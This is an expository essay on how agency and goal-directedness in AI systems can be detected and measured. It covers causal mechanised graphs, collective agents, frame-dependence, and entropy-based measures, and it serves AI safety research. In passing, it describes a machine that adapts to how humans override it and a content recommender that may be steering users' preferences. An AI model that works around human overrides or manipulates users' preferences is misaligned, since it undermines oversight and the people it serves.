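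To test whether the response has a purpose, the experimenter makes a second cut, between the decision and its effects, for instance by tilting the floor so steeply that the mouse always slides to the right. Both directions then yield $q$, whatever $q$ is. A mouse that chooses a direction in order to get cheese now has no reason to change its choice when the cheese moves. If it kept turning towards the side where the cheese usually was, its behaviour would be more like a reflex.

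An edge between mechanisms is terminal if the response persists under the first cut and disappears under the second. The edge $\tilde U \to \tilde D$ meets both conditions, but $\tilde X \to \tilde D$ fails the first. If the mouse also enjoyed standing on the right for its own sake, it would still respond to the ice after the coin toss had replaced the usual cheese, and $\tilde X \to \tilde D$ would be terminal too.

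### Reading off the agents

The whole procedure has five steps:

1. For each pair of variables, vary one while holding all the others fixed, and draw an edge if the other responds.
2. For each edge from a mechanism $\tilde W$ to a mechanism $\tilde V$, cut $W$ off from its effects and vary $\tilde W$ again. If $\tilde V$ still responds, label the edge terminal.
3. Now cut $V$ off from its effects instead. If $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$, remove the label.
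4. Wherever a terminal edge runs from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$, call $V$ a decision and $W$ a utility. Every other variable is a chance variable.
5. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal edges connect their mechanisms, directly or through others.

In the mouse example, the only terminal edge runs from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$, so the direction is a decision, finding the cheese is a utility, and the final position is a chance variable. A modeller would normally have assumed these labels.

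The fifth step can assign decisions made at different times to the same agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the procedure to a model in which a machine makes two decisions in succession and a human may override either one. Terminal edges run from the same utility to both decisions, so both belong to one agent. The graph also has an edge from the rule for overriding to the machine's rule, because a machine that knows how a human tends to override it can usually do better by taking that into account. In 2021, Langlois and Everitt drew this situation with the machine's policy as an ordinary decision, which could suggest that the machine observes each override before it acts. Giving the rule its own mechanism variable makes clear that the machine can know how overriding works in general without knowing whether it will happen this time.

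In other cases the terminal edges fall into separate groups. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) draw the mechanised graph of a standard game in which two people choose independently between an opera and a football match. If both choose the opera, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both choose football, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. The first person's rule responds to her own payoffs and to the second person's rule. It doesn't respond directly to his payoffs, which make no difference to her if his rule stays the same. His choice matters to her only through her own payoff, so the edge between their rules isn't terminal. Each decision shares a terminal edge only with its own payoff, so the procedure finds two agents.

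The procedure can also find no agents. If $X$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $Z$, but no mechanism responds to any other, there are no terminal edges, and the result is an ordinary causal graph.

### What the theorem guarantees

Kenton and colleagues' first theorem concerns a system that really is a game, with decisions, utilities and agents unknown to the experimenter. Under five assumptions, the procedure correctly recovers all of them, along with every edge between the object-level variables. The table states each assumption and gives one way the procedure could go wrong without it.

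| Assumption | Possible error without it |
|---|---|
| Each agent has at least one decision and one utility, causal paths from its decisions to its own utilities link all of them together, and it shares no utility with another agent | Agents get merged or overlooked |
| Agents choose the best available policy in every situation, whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms | An agent that fails to adapt looks like a rock |
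| An agent that has several equally good policies always picks the same one | An arbitrary switch looks like a response |
| Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges | Something else passes for a decision |
| The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way | No available experiment brings out the response |

The proof that the procedure finds every decision describes an experiment. The first assumption guarantees a causal path from the decision to one of the agent's utilities. The fifth allows the experimenter to make each variable on that path copy the one before it, so that the utility equals the agent's choice, 0 or 1. The agent chooses 1, then switches to 0 when the experimenter reverses the rule for the utility. If the decision has no effects, reversing the rule doesn't change the agent's choice, because every choice is equally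 good and the agent always breaks ties in the same way. The edge from the utility's mechanism to the decision's is therefore terminal.

The other half of the guarantee, that nothing else is mistaken for a decision, has much weaker support because it follows directly from the fourth assumption, which states that nothing else has an incoming terminal edge. So the claim that everything that adapts in this way is an agent is a definition rather than a result of the theorem, and one has to judge it by whether it gives sensible answers.

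Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the most restrictive and the others more benign. It excludes agents that share a utility, which the procedure treats as one agent, and some agents that influence their own utility only through someone else's reaction. Suppose Ann's choice affects only Bob's payoff, while Bob's choice, which he makes without seeing hers, affects both payoffs. Bob's best rule depends on Ann's rule, so Ann could benefit from being the kind of person Bob wants to reward. But no path leads from her choice itself to her payoff, so the procedure classifies her choice and her payoff as chance variables.

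The second assumption may also be demanding in practice, since few learning systems find the best policy after every possible change to their environment. But the procedure doesn't need all five assumptions just to find a decision. It will do so under four weaker conditions:

- The model includes the relevant utility, or some variable on the path from the decision to it.
- That variable matters enough to the agent to shape its behaviour.
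- The experimenter can intervene on mechanisms in a way that changes which policy is best.
- The agent's policy can respond to those changes.

Under these conditions alone, the procedure may also label as decisions some variables that aren't.

Two further theorems relate a mechanised graph to a game graph, the simpler diagram of decisions, utilities and chance variables. A third algorithm starts from the game graph and works out the edges between mechanisms. It uses a criterion of strategic relevance that Daphne Koller and Brian Milch published in 2003. Roughly, a variable's mechanism is relevant to a decision if knowing about a change in it could alter the best choice, even given everything the agent observes when it decides. For the mouse, both the ice and the cheese's distribution are relevant. If the mouse could see the cheese before choosing, the cheese's usual location would no longer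 matter to it.

Under the five assumptions, converting a game graph into a mechanised graph and back always returns the original. Starting from a mechanised graph, the same round trip returns the original only if every mechanism that responds to another belongs to a decision. Only a mechanised graph can show one chance variable's rule responding to another's, so safety analyses that rely on the game graph alone can go wrong, as Kenton and colleagues found when they re-examined a proposed recommender system.

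### Independent mechanisms

Much causal research assumes that mechanisms don't respond to one another, so an intervention can replace one mechanism in a model and leave the rest unchanged. In an example from *Causality in the human niche* (2025), turning on a hose makes the ground wet but doesn't change how rain makes it wet.

Under the principle of independent causal mechanisms, changing one mechanism doesn't change the others, and knowing one provides no information about the others. In the textbook example, countries differ in how much of their land is high up, but the physical relation between altitude and temperature is the same everywhere, and someone who learns how mountainous a country is learns nothing about that relation. According to Kenton and colleagues, this principle has become the main guiding assumption in machine learning methods that use causality.

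The mouse violates both parts of the principle. When the experimenter moves the cheese, the mouse's rule changes too. If the ice is the same as in the first row of the table, anyone who sees that the mouse has learnt to go right can infer that the cheese is usually on the right. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the principle fails for any agent's decision rule and for any mechanism that is strategically relevant to such a rule. They expect problems with sociological data and with data that reinforcement learning agents generate during training. Their procedure could in theory help by identifying the mechanisms for which the principle fails.

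Methods for social data still use the assumption. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), which includes applications to social surveys, models data from several populations by letting some mechanisms differ between them. Some mechanisms can be less stable than others, but the paper assumes that whether one changes in a given population is independent of whether any other does. This assumption could fail if a new tax changes how take-home pay depends on hours worked, because people who know about the tax may then choose their hours differently, and the two mechanisms would change together. How much such dependence would distort the results of a particular survey presumably depends on how strongly people react.

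### Running the procedure

The discovery procedure is precisely specified, but Kenton and colleagues applied it only in thought experiments, reasoning about what each system would do rather than running the procedure on a trained system. The review of related research by Jørgensen and colleagues in 2026 mentions attempts to measure the goal-directedness of reinforcement learning agents and language models, but no use of the procedure on either.

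One obstacle is the number of experiments required. Zachary Kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, in a comment on his and his colleagues' summary on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The mouse example has six variables, counting mechanisms, and so 30 ordered pairs to test. But this estimate seems to account only for the number of pairs. As written, the algorithm may also have to try every combination of values for the variables it holds fixed, and ten variables with two values each have 1,024 combinations. More efficient methods of causal discovery exist, but they usually require further assumptions. Kenton also suggested merging variables to reduce their number, and expected this to change how many agents the procedure finds but not whether it finds any.

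Each experiment on a trained AI system also takes a lot of computation. A network whose weights no longer change can't adapt to a new environment, so the system that might pass the test is the network together with its training process. To see whether that system responds to a change in a mechanism, the experimenter would have to train the network again under the new conditions. Each row of the mouse's table would then be a separate training run. Kenton and colleagues see the best prospects for automatic discovery where experiments are easy to run, as in software simulations.

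Ryan Carey, who had worked on causal models of games, raised a more basic difficulty in the same online discussion. The procedure assumes that someone has already divided the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms. A physical system doesn't come with this division, and Carey doubted that there was always a right answer about what counts as a policy. He thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to provide a practical way to do it.

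Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, agreed that the method depends on the division, but said that repeated play provides one, as in the bandit algorithm example. He also argued that the work's main value was conceptual and that whether practical algorithms exist was "almost irrelevant". His reply is reasonable if the aim is to clarify what researchers mean by an agent, but less satisfying for someone who wants assurance about a particular AI system, which was one of the paper's original motivations. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that discovers agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions", a qualification missing from the 2022 abstract.

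### Other kinds of rationality

The mechanised graphs in *Discovering Agents* are a variant of a framework for games in general, later published in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023). *Discovering Agents* assumes that every agent plays a best response and that the model has exactly one solution. The game of opera and football has three solutions: both people choose the opera, both choose football, or each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. The discovery procedure still works there because each experiment fixes the other person's rule, but a prediction of how the system behaves without interference would have to consider all three solutions.

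Hammond and colleagues allow for this by replacing the single rule that an agent would choose with a set of rules that it might choose. They call the link between a situation and this set a rationality relation. Best response is one such relation, and others can represent other ways of making decisions. A researcher can then ask whether an intervention would raise a player's expected payoff in every equilibrium of the game. The paper comes with a software library for these calculations.

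The framework also covers counterfactual questions, about what would have happened on a particular occasion if something had been different. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025), a survey of causality and game theory, omits counterfactuals because their practical usefulness is under scrutiny. This doesn't affect the search for agents, which relies only on the results of interventions.

In 2026, Jørgensen and colleagues made a further change by treating utilities as functions of the variables in the graph. In the earlier models, a utility is itself a variable, like the mouse's cheese. This causes a problem if, for example, one person wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible. Their two utility variables would be linked by logic rather than by cause and effect, and an experimenter couldn't vary one independently of the other. In the new model,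 the number of bicycles is a variable in the graph, and each person's utility is a function of it.

Jørgensen and colleagues then define an agent relative to a utility function and a rationality relation. A mechanism is an agent if, in every situation, it is one of the rules that the relation allows for that utility function. If every outcome has the same utility, every rule is a best response, so even the rock qualifies. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two situations, which excludes the rock. But something that responds haphazardly to its surroundings would still count as a non-trivial agent relative to a constant utility function. The definition is informative only when the proposed utility function rules out some behaviour.

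### Groups that behave like one agent

This new definition is mainly meant to determine when several agents together amount to one. Jørgensen and colleagues compare a detailed model with a simpler one in which a single variable may stand for a whole group. The simpler model is valid if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions. Changing the detailed model and then summarising the result should give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the simpler model. If a variable that stands for a group in a valid simpler model is an agent, the group is a collective agent.

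They prove that, under certain conditions, parts that don't adapt can't form a group that does. If each part's mechanism never responds to any other mechanism, the group can't be a non-trivial agent in the simpler model. This holds provided that every change in the simpler model corresponds to some change in the detailed one, and that the simpler model keeps all the information about the variables that directly influence the group.

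Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries. Each citizen benefits from their own country's pollution, up to a point, and suffers from the world total. Each country sets its pollution by one of three voting methods. The researchers changed individual citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the resulting equilibrium. They then trained a neural network to translate these interventions into changes in the goals of five imaginary agents, one for each country. They tested its predictions on 500 new interventions against a baseline that always predicts the pollution levels from before the intervention. The errors reported are averages, summed over the five countries.

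| Voting method | Error when countries are agents | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, with payments that reward honesty | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

With the first method, each country chooses what is best for its citizens in total, so it provably behaves as a single agent, and the result mainly confirms that the training worked. The median-vote result is more informative because there was no such proof, yet treating each country as an agent still removed almost 89% of the baseline error. When a random citizen decides, the country has a different goal each time, and modelling it as one agent does worse than ignoring the interventions.

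These countries are simulated, and their citizens choose rationally by assumption. The models describe only the equilibrium that agents reach, not how they get there, so they don't cover learning agents whose strategies keep cycling. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest multi-agent reinforcement learning as a natural testbed, but leave applications to it and to language model agents for future work.

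## Choosing the variables and the boundary

Before running a causal experiment, researchers have to decide what the system includes and which variables describe it. The same system may pass or fail the test for agency depending on these choices.

### A thermostat and the people who made it

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt when its action has a different effect, so it isn't an agent under the definition Kenton and colleagues propose. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have made it switch the device on when the room is hot. The thermostat and its designers together do adapt, so that larger system is an agent.

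Kenton and colleagues treat trained reinforcement learning policies the same way. In general, the training process is an agent, but the finished policy isn't, because it no longer changes. They concede that having to consider how a system was created may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

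The valve and the rock from the first section support this view. Both block the pipe, and neither would change size if the pipe were widened. The valve differs from the rock in its history, since an engineer would have made a larger valve for a wider pipe.

This reasoning has the drawback of extending agency very widely. In his online reply to Carey, Everitt treated even a spinal reflex as the result of a decision by evolution, because other conditions would have produced other reflexes. By that standard, almost any useful organ or tool is part of some agent. Yet AlphaGo's policy network doesn't count as an agent on its own, even though it still plays to win after training. Someone about to play against it has little reason to care whether the goal belongs to the network or to its training.

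Whether to include the creation process depends on the question. It has to be included to find out whether an outcome came about because something aimed at it, but left out to find out whether an installed system will cope with new conditions. Everitt was interested in "proper agents", which are agents in themselves and don't just inherit their agency from whatever produced them. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He described his thoughts on this as half-developed.

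Large language models are harder to classify because the answer depends on how their policy is defined. Their weights usually stay the same after training, but they respond to their context window, the text a model can take into account when it produces its next word. Suppose such a model controls the heater by typing commands, and it receives a message that the heater now cools. A capable model will probably reverse its commands without any retraining. If its policy is the rule for choosing the next command from the whole context, the policy hasn't changed, because the message is just one more observation. If its policy is the rule for choosing a command from the temperature during the rest of the conversation, the policy has changed because the commands now have a different effect.

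The same choice arises with people. One could describe a person as a fixed rule that maps everything she has experienced to her next action, and under that description she never adapts either. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because humans usually adapt when suitably informed, and they mention that humans are easy to inform in ordinary language. If telling a person about a change is a fair way to test whether she adapts, the same test is presumably fair for a language model.

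An experimenter could therefore run the test within conversations, telling the model in some that the heater heats and in others that it cools. The experimenter should also repeat the comparison after disconnecting the switch and telling the model so. If the model still reversed its commands, it would be reacting to the wording rather than to what the commands do. A model that passed might still miss an unannounced change, so some runs should provide only temperature readings.

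### Leaving a variable out

The labels that the discovery procedure gives to variables also depend on which other variables the model includes. Suppose the model of the mouse on the icy floor omits the cheese and contains only the direction the mouse chooses and its final position. The mouse still changes direction when the ice changes. In the full model, the experimenter could cut the link from position to cheese and show that the mouse cares about its position only for the sake of the cheese. The smaller model lacks that link, so the procedure labels the position a utility, as if the mouse wanted to be on the right regardless of the cheese. In general, if a model omits a utility but includes its direct causes, those causes look like utilities.

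If the model includes the cheese again but omits the direction, the mechanism for the mouse's position becomes how often the mouse ends up on each side, instead of the chance of slipping. This frequency changes when the cheese moves, because the mouse chooses differently, so the procedure labels the position a decision. If a model omits a decision but includes its direct effects, those effects look like decisions.

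Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint determines what kind of thermometer gets made, which determines whether the readings are correct.

| Variables in the model | Apparent decision | Apparent utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
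| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

They find all three results reasonable. Someone decided to produce this kind of thermometer, and the designer chose a blueprint to get it. The results are consistent because the thermometer's mechanism means different things in different models. It is the way a workshop turns blueprints into thermometers if the model includes the blueprint, and which thermometers get made if it doesn't.

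Every model in the table contains a decision. An agent disappears if the modeller leaves out everything its decision affects. In a model that includes the mouse's direction but not its position or the cheese, the procedure cannot show that the choice serves a purpose.

### Two agents or one

The number of agents can depend on how detailed the model is. In some reinforcement learning systems, a critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and an actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Kenton and colleagues find two agents in a detailed model of such a system. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is higher the closer that prediction is to the actual reward. But a coarser model that contains only the action, the resulting state and the reward has one agent, whose utility is the reward itself.

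Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate but, as Jørgensen and colleagues point out, give no argument for the coarser one. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that it is a valid simplification in the sense of the previous section, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of interventions. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.2 and another gives 0.7, and an experimenter swaps the two rewards. In the detailed model, the critic learns to swap its predictions and the actor follows them. In the coarser model, an agent that wants reward switches to the better action. The two models can therefore differ in the number of agents while predicting the same behaviour.

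When two agents share a utility, the procedure merges them even in a detailed model. Suppose a woman who knows whether she wants tea or coffee presses one of two buttons. A robot sees which button she pressed, but not what she wants, and fetches a drink. Both succeed if she gets the drink she wanted. This is a simple assistance game, in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences without observing them directly. Terminal edges run from the shared utility to both decisions, so the procedure assigns both decisions to a single agent. That may be good enough for predicting what the pair will do, but it hides that the robot has to infer what she wants.

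Kenton and colleagues believe that the edges in such cases are correct and that the error comes from how the procedure groups decisions. One remedy they suggest, but leave to future work, is to look for loops among the decision rules. The woman's best rule for pressing buttons depends on how the robot interprets them, and the robot's best rule depends on how she uses them. If she fetched her own drink and remembered what she wanted, she wouldn't have to interpret her own button presses, and there would be no loop.

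The procedure also misses some agents entirely, such as Ann in the previous section, who can influence her own payoff only through Bob's reaction. Here too the edges contain the missing information, since a path leads from Ann's rule to Bob's rule, then to his choice, and then to her payoff. But the theorem assumes that each agent optimises as if the other's rule were fixed. Every choice then gives Ann the same payoff, and she always breaks ties in the same way, so she never adapts and the procedure can't distinguish her from the rock. A real Ann might notice that Bob rewards generosity and become more generous. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to use this kind of influence.

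### Where the agent ends

Universal reinforcement learning takes the boundary between agent and environment as given, but its location matters. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) considers programs that learn to play video games, which often reduce the resolution of the screen before a neural network processes the image. This step can be counted as part of the agent or the environment. Many learning algorithms behave identically either way, but some quantities that researchers use to analyse them change.

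Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, A and B, and only one possible action, which earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner can't tell the situations apart and predicts 0.5 in both. If whatever hides the difference is part of the agent, the correct values are 1 and 0, so both predictions are wrong. If it is part of the environment, there is only one situation, with a random reward, and 0.5 is exactly right. A standard type of theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 under the second boundary, but only −0.5 under the first. The learner actually earns 0.5 on average under either boundary, because it has only one action to take.

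The choice of boundary can also change the best achievable performance. Suppose a player guesses the results of coin tosses that a computer simulates with a pseudorandom number generator. If the environment's state is only what appears on the screen, no policy can be right more than half the time. If the state includes the contents of the computer's memory, the next toss is already determined, and the best policy is always right. Always guessing heads is right half the time in both cases. More generally, Jiang notes that a fixed policy's expected reward from the usual starting conditions doesn't depend on the boundary, but the optimal policy and its value do. Regret is the difference between the optimal value and the policy's expected reward, so it also depends on the boundary. Always guessing heads has an average regret of 0 per toss if the state is only what appears on the screen, and 0.5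 if it includes the computer's memory.

### The argument that agency is frame-dependent

Abel and colleagues draw on Jiang's work and the causal definition to argue that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame. A frame consists of four commitments, one for each part of the definition in the first section.

| Part of the definition | What the observer has to choose | Example |
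|---|---|---|
| Individuality | A boundary | A stick may count as part of the person using it or as part of her surroundings |
| Source of action | A reference object, such as a set of causal variables | The thermometer looks like a decision if the blueprint is missing |
| Normativity, or having a goal | A principle for telling meaningful goals from empty ones | A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock |
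| Adaptivity | Which changes in behaviour count | A language model adapts within a conversation while its weights stay the same |

The stick example comes from the physicist Niels Bohr, who thought the answer depended on what the person was doing with the stick. A boundary could be a cut in a graph or a Markov blanket, which is defined by statistical independence. On adaptivity, Abel and colleagues follow Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so what matters is what it adapts to. They also cite a 2023 theorem that any policy can count as adaptive or not, depending on which changes one considers meaningful.

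Abel and colleagues say their argument doesn't depend on individuality alone, because the other three properties are frame-dependent as well. This is their answer to the objection that choosing a boundary only means choosing which system to talk about. They also expect their conclusion to hold whichever definition of agency prevails. They describe their case as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof and a rigorous definition of a frame to future work.

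Abel and colleagues' claims about the separate properties are weaker than their general conclusion may suggest. They claim that nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries, that two plausible sets of variables sometimes give different answers about whether there is an agent, and that many systems are adaptive in one frame but not in another. These claims don't imply that every system is an agent in some frames but not in others. A healthy adult human may be an agent in every plausible frame. Measuring her agency would still require a frame, but every plausible frame would give the same result, just as observers in different frames all measure the same speed of light in a vacuum.

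The four commitments also seem to be of two kinds. Choosing a boundary or a set of variables determines what one describes, while choosing which goals are meaningful, or which changes count as adaptation, is more like deciding what a word means. If one person sets the threshold for "tall" at 180 cm and another sets it at 190 cm, they will disagree about who is tall, but this doesn't make height relative to the observer.

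### Relative or arbitrary

Abel and colleagues call the commitments arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than calling agency relative. Velocity, for example, is relative but not arbitrary. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h on a train going 100 km/h is moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Anyone who uses the same frame gets the same answer, and adding the train's velocity converts the first answer into the second. Some facts, such as how fast two passengers are moving relative to each other, don't depend on the frame.

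Adlam's *Wigner's Frame* (2025) uses symmetries in physics to distinguish properties that are meaningful only relative to an external reference system from those that are meaningful without one. *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* (2025) argues that a theory that singles out no observer must supply rules for comparing different observers' accounts.

Agency, like velocity, is measured relative to a frame. Once the variables are fixed, experiments determine which of them are decisions, and two researchers who use the same variables should get the same answer. Some rules also relate one frame to another. A modeller can predict how the labels shift when a decision or a utility is left out. The criterion for valid simplifications relates models at different levels of detail, and Jiang's analysis identifies quantities that stay the same when the boundary changes. These rules cover only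 the choice of variables and boundary, so they don't help two people who disagree about which goals are meaningful.

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) makes frames more precise. It defines an agent relative to an explicit list of choices, which include what counts as outside the system, which large-scale patterns count as objects, and how far ahead to look for the effects of actions. The list also includes a maintenance policy, because many objects persist only if something maintains them. The paper denies that the dependence on these choices is an arbitrary observer effect, since they are part of specifying the level of description, and it compares systems only under matching choices. This should make results reproducible, but doesn't by itself show how results under different choices are related.

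*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026), by contrast, favors an account of how agents initiate their own actions. It notes that under approaches like Dennett's, the interpretation of agency may vary with how much agency the observer assumes. If the paper's preferred account succeeded, the source of action might no longer depend on the observer, but someone would still have to specify the agent's boundary.

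Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame. They suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could become a rule for choosing the frame that best predicts or explains a system's behaviour. The purpose of the analysis can also justify a choice of frame. For example, an engineer who wants to know whether a thermostat will still work after someone rewires the heater has a good reason to leave the thermostat's designers out of the model.

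### Practical rules

Kenton and colleagues offer some advice on choosing variables:

- Include the aspects of the world that an agent might use or value. For a system that recommends content, these include the content it selects and the users' preferences.
- Make sure it is clear how to measure and set every variable, including the mechanisms. This can be difficult, since a researcher can easily change what a recommender shows but not how people's opinions respond to it.
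- Give each variable a set of values that covers every possibility without overlaps.
- Avoid variables that constrain each other by logic. If one variable is whether the room is above 20°C and another is whether it is below 18°C, an experimenter can't make both true, although the procedure requires setting each one independently.
- State whether each variable is object-level or a mechanism.

The examples in this section also suggest that a researcher should say whether the system includes the process that created it. If a variable looks like a goal, the researcher can add the variables downstream of it and cut the link to them to see whether it still looks like one. The mouse's position looked like a goal only while the cheese was left out of the model. If a coarser model contains fewer agents, the researcher can check whether it still predicts the effects of interventions, as it does for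 the actor and critic.

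## Measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal

The causal test gives a yes or no answer. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 60% of the time and a mouse that always does so may both pass, although the reliable mouse seems to pursue the cheese more strongly. Several researchers have proposed numerical measures instead. Most start from Dennett's idea that attributing a goal to a system is justified if it helps predict what the system does.

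### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues compare two ways of predicting a system's outputs from its inputs. One treats the system as a device, which follows some rule for responding to what has happened so far. The other treats it as an agent, which has some goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. The observer knows neither the rule nor the goal, so each side of the comparison is a mixture, a weighted average over many rules or many goals. If the device mixture gives the observed outputs a probability of $M_d$, the agent mixture gives them $M_g$, and the observer starts with even odds, then

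$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Each agent in the mixture has some error rate, and the calculation averages over all possible rates. Suppose a system makes ten moves on a grid, choosing each time from four directions, one of which is best for a given goal. If all ten moves are the best ones, the probability that an agent with that goal would make them is 1/11. If three of the ten are wrong, the probability falls to 1/35,640, still far higher than the 1/1,048,576 that comes from choosing each direction at random.

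In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent mixture had four goals, one for each balloon. A device chose its direction from its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it, and there are about $10^{14}$ possible rules for doing this. The researchers made the triangle follow various paths and calculated the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each mixture assigned to each path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

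| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

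A triangle that followed the walls was also classified as a device. The result for the triangle that changed direction depends on allowing agents to switch goals occasionally. Without this, the agent description scores 92.1 and the triangle is classified as a device.

The method compares only two mixtures, so it can favour one even when both describe the movement poorly. When the triangle moves randomly, the method assigns a probability of 0.92 to the triangle being a device, but a forecast that gave every direction a probability of 1/4 would have scored 138.6, better than either mixture.

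The figures also show that this probability reflects the evidence that a system has a goal, rather than how strongly it pursues one. The agent description leads by 11.5 for the triangle that took a long detour, but by only 6.9 for the one that went straight to its balloon. The inefficient trip was longer, so it gave the observer more moves to explain and therefore stronger evidence of a goal.

In principle, the mixtures could cover every computable device and every computable goal, weighted by simplicity as in Solomonoff's prior. Orseau and colleagues describe this as inverting AIXI, since it works back from actions to a goal. But some computable devices are programs that plan for a goal. If a general planning program takes 500 bits, describing an agent as a device takes at most about 500 bits more than describing it as an agent, however long the record. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising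 devices for their computing time as well as their length. But the time agents spend planning is not penalised, so almost everything may then look like an agent. They propose to compensate by doubling the penalty for the length of the goal. The size of this extra penalty seems to be a matter of choice, and borderline classifications presumably depend on it.

### Small choices and lucky rocks

Orseau and colleagues' own formulas bear out one objection from Kenton and colleagues, that the method fails when a system has very few possible behaviours. Suppose a system faces the same situation $T$ times and picks one of two options, and the only possible goals are to favour one option or the other. If it picks the first option $k$ times, the device mixture gives the record a probability of

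$$\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{k}}$$

and so does the agent mixture. The probability that the system is an agent therefore stays at exactly 1/2, even if it makes the same choice a million times.

The other objection, that an accidental fit can look like a goal, is weaker for the rock that blocks a pipe. A rock does the same thing whatever happens, so a very short rule predicts its behavior, and adding a goal doesn't improve the prediction. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about a falling stone, noting that "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. To look like an agent by luck, a system would have to respond correctly in many different situations. With 20 situations and two possible responses to each, a rule chosen at random would get them all right about once in a million tries.

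Even when luck is ruled out, a system can appear to pursue one goal because it is pursuing another that produces the same behavior. Suppose the magenta balloon always hangs beside a lamp and the triangle heads for the light. Every trip then supports the conclusion that the triangle wants the balloon, and a longer record only makes the observer more confident. Someone would have to move the lamp to find out which one the triangle is heading for. Kenton and colleagues propose this kind of experiment.

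### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that comes in degrees. The measure is how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

This requires a prediction for agents that pursue the goal imperfectly. For each level of expected utility that is possible, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as it can be. Such a policy has maximum entropy, entropy being a measure of unpredictability, and it assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does. The score of a policy $\pi$ is the accuracy of the best prediction from this set, $\Pi_U$, minus the accuracy of random guessing:

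$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_{D} \left[\log \pi'(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right]$$

The sum runs over the system's decisions $D$. $\text{Pa}_D$ is what the system observes before a decision, and $|D|$ is the number of options.

Take a mouse that sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction also says 80%. Using logarithms to base 2, its average accuracy is $0.8 \log_2 0.8 + 0.2 \log_2 0.2 = -0.72$, and a random guess has an accuracy of $-1$. The mouse's score is therefore 0.28 bits, which is 1 minus the entropy of an 80:20 choice. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which turn 0.28 into 0.19 and the maximum of 1 into 0.69.)

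| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |
| 0% | 1 |

In the last row, the mouse always avoids the cheese but still gets the maximum score, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that such a mouse could get a negative score instead, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity.

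A system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions and the number of options in each, so ten decisions with two options each allow up to 10 bits. A score of 2 bits is therefore the highest possible for two such decisions but low for ten.

The measure adapts Brian Ziebart's maximum causal entropy method from inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the utility function that best explains a system's behavior among weighted sums of features the researcher has chosen. MacDermott and colleagues instead ask how well a given utility function explains the behavior. Putting that function directly into Ziebart's formula would make the answer depend on the function's scale. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, utilities of 1 and −1 would predict the correct move with a probability of 0.88, while utilities of 2 and −2 would give 0.98,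 although both pairs express the same preference. The new measure avoids this by considering every level of competence and using the one that best predicts the behavior.

Researchers often don't know what goal a system might have. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown direction. Their method is to choose target variables, consider a whole class of utility functions over them, and report the highest score in the class. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, only three utility functions differ in substance: one rewards getting the cheese, one rewards not getting it, and one values both outcomes equally.

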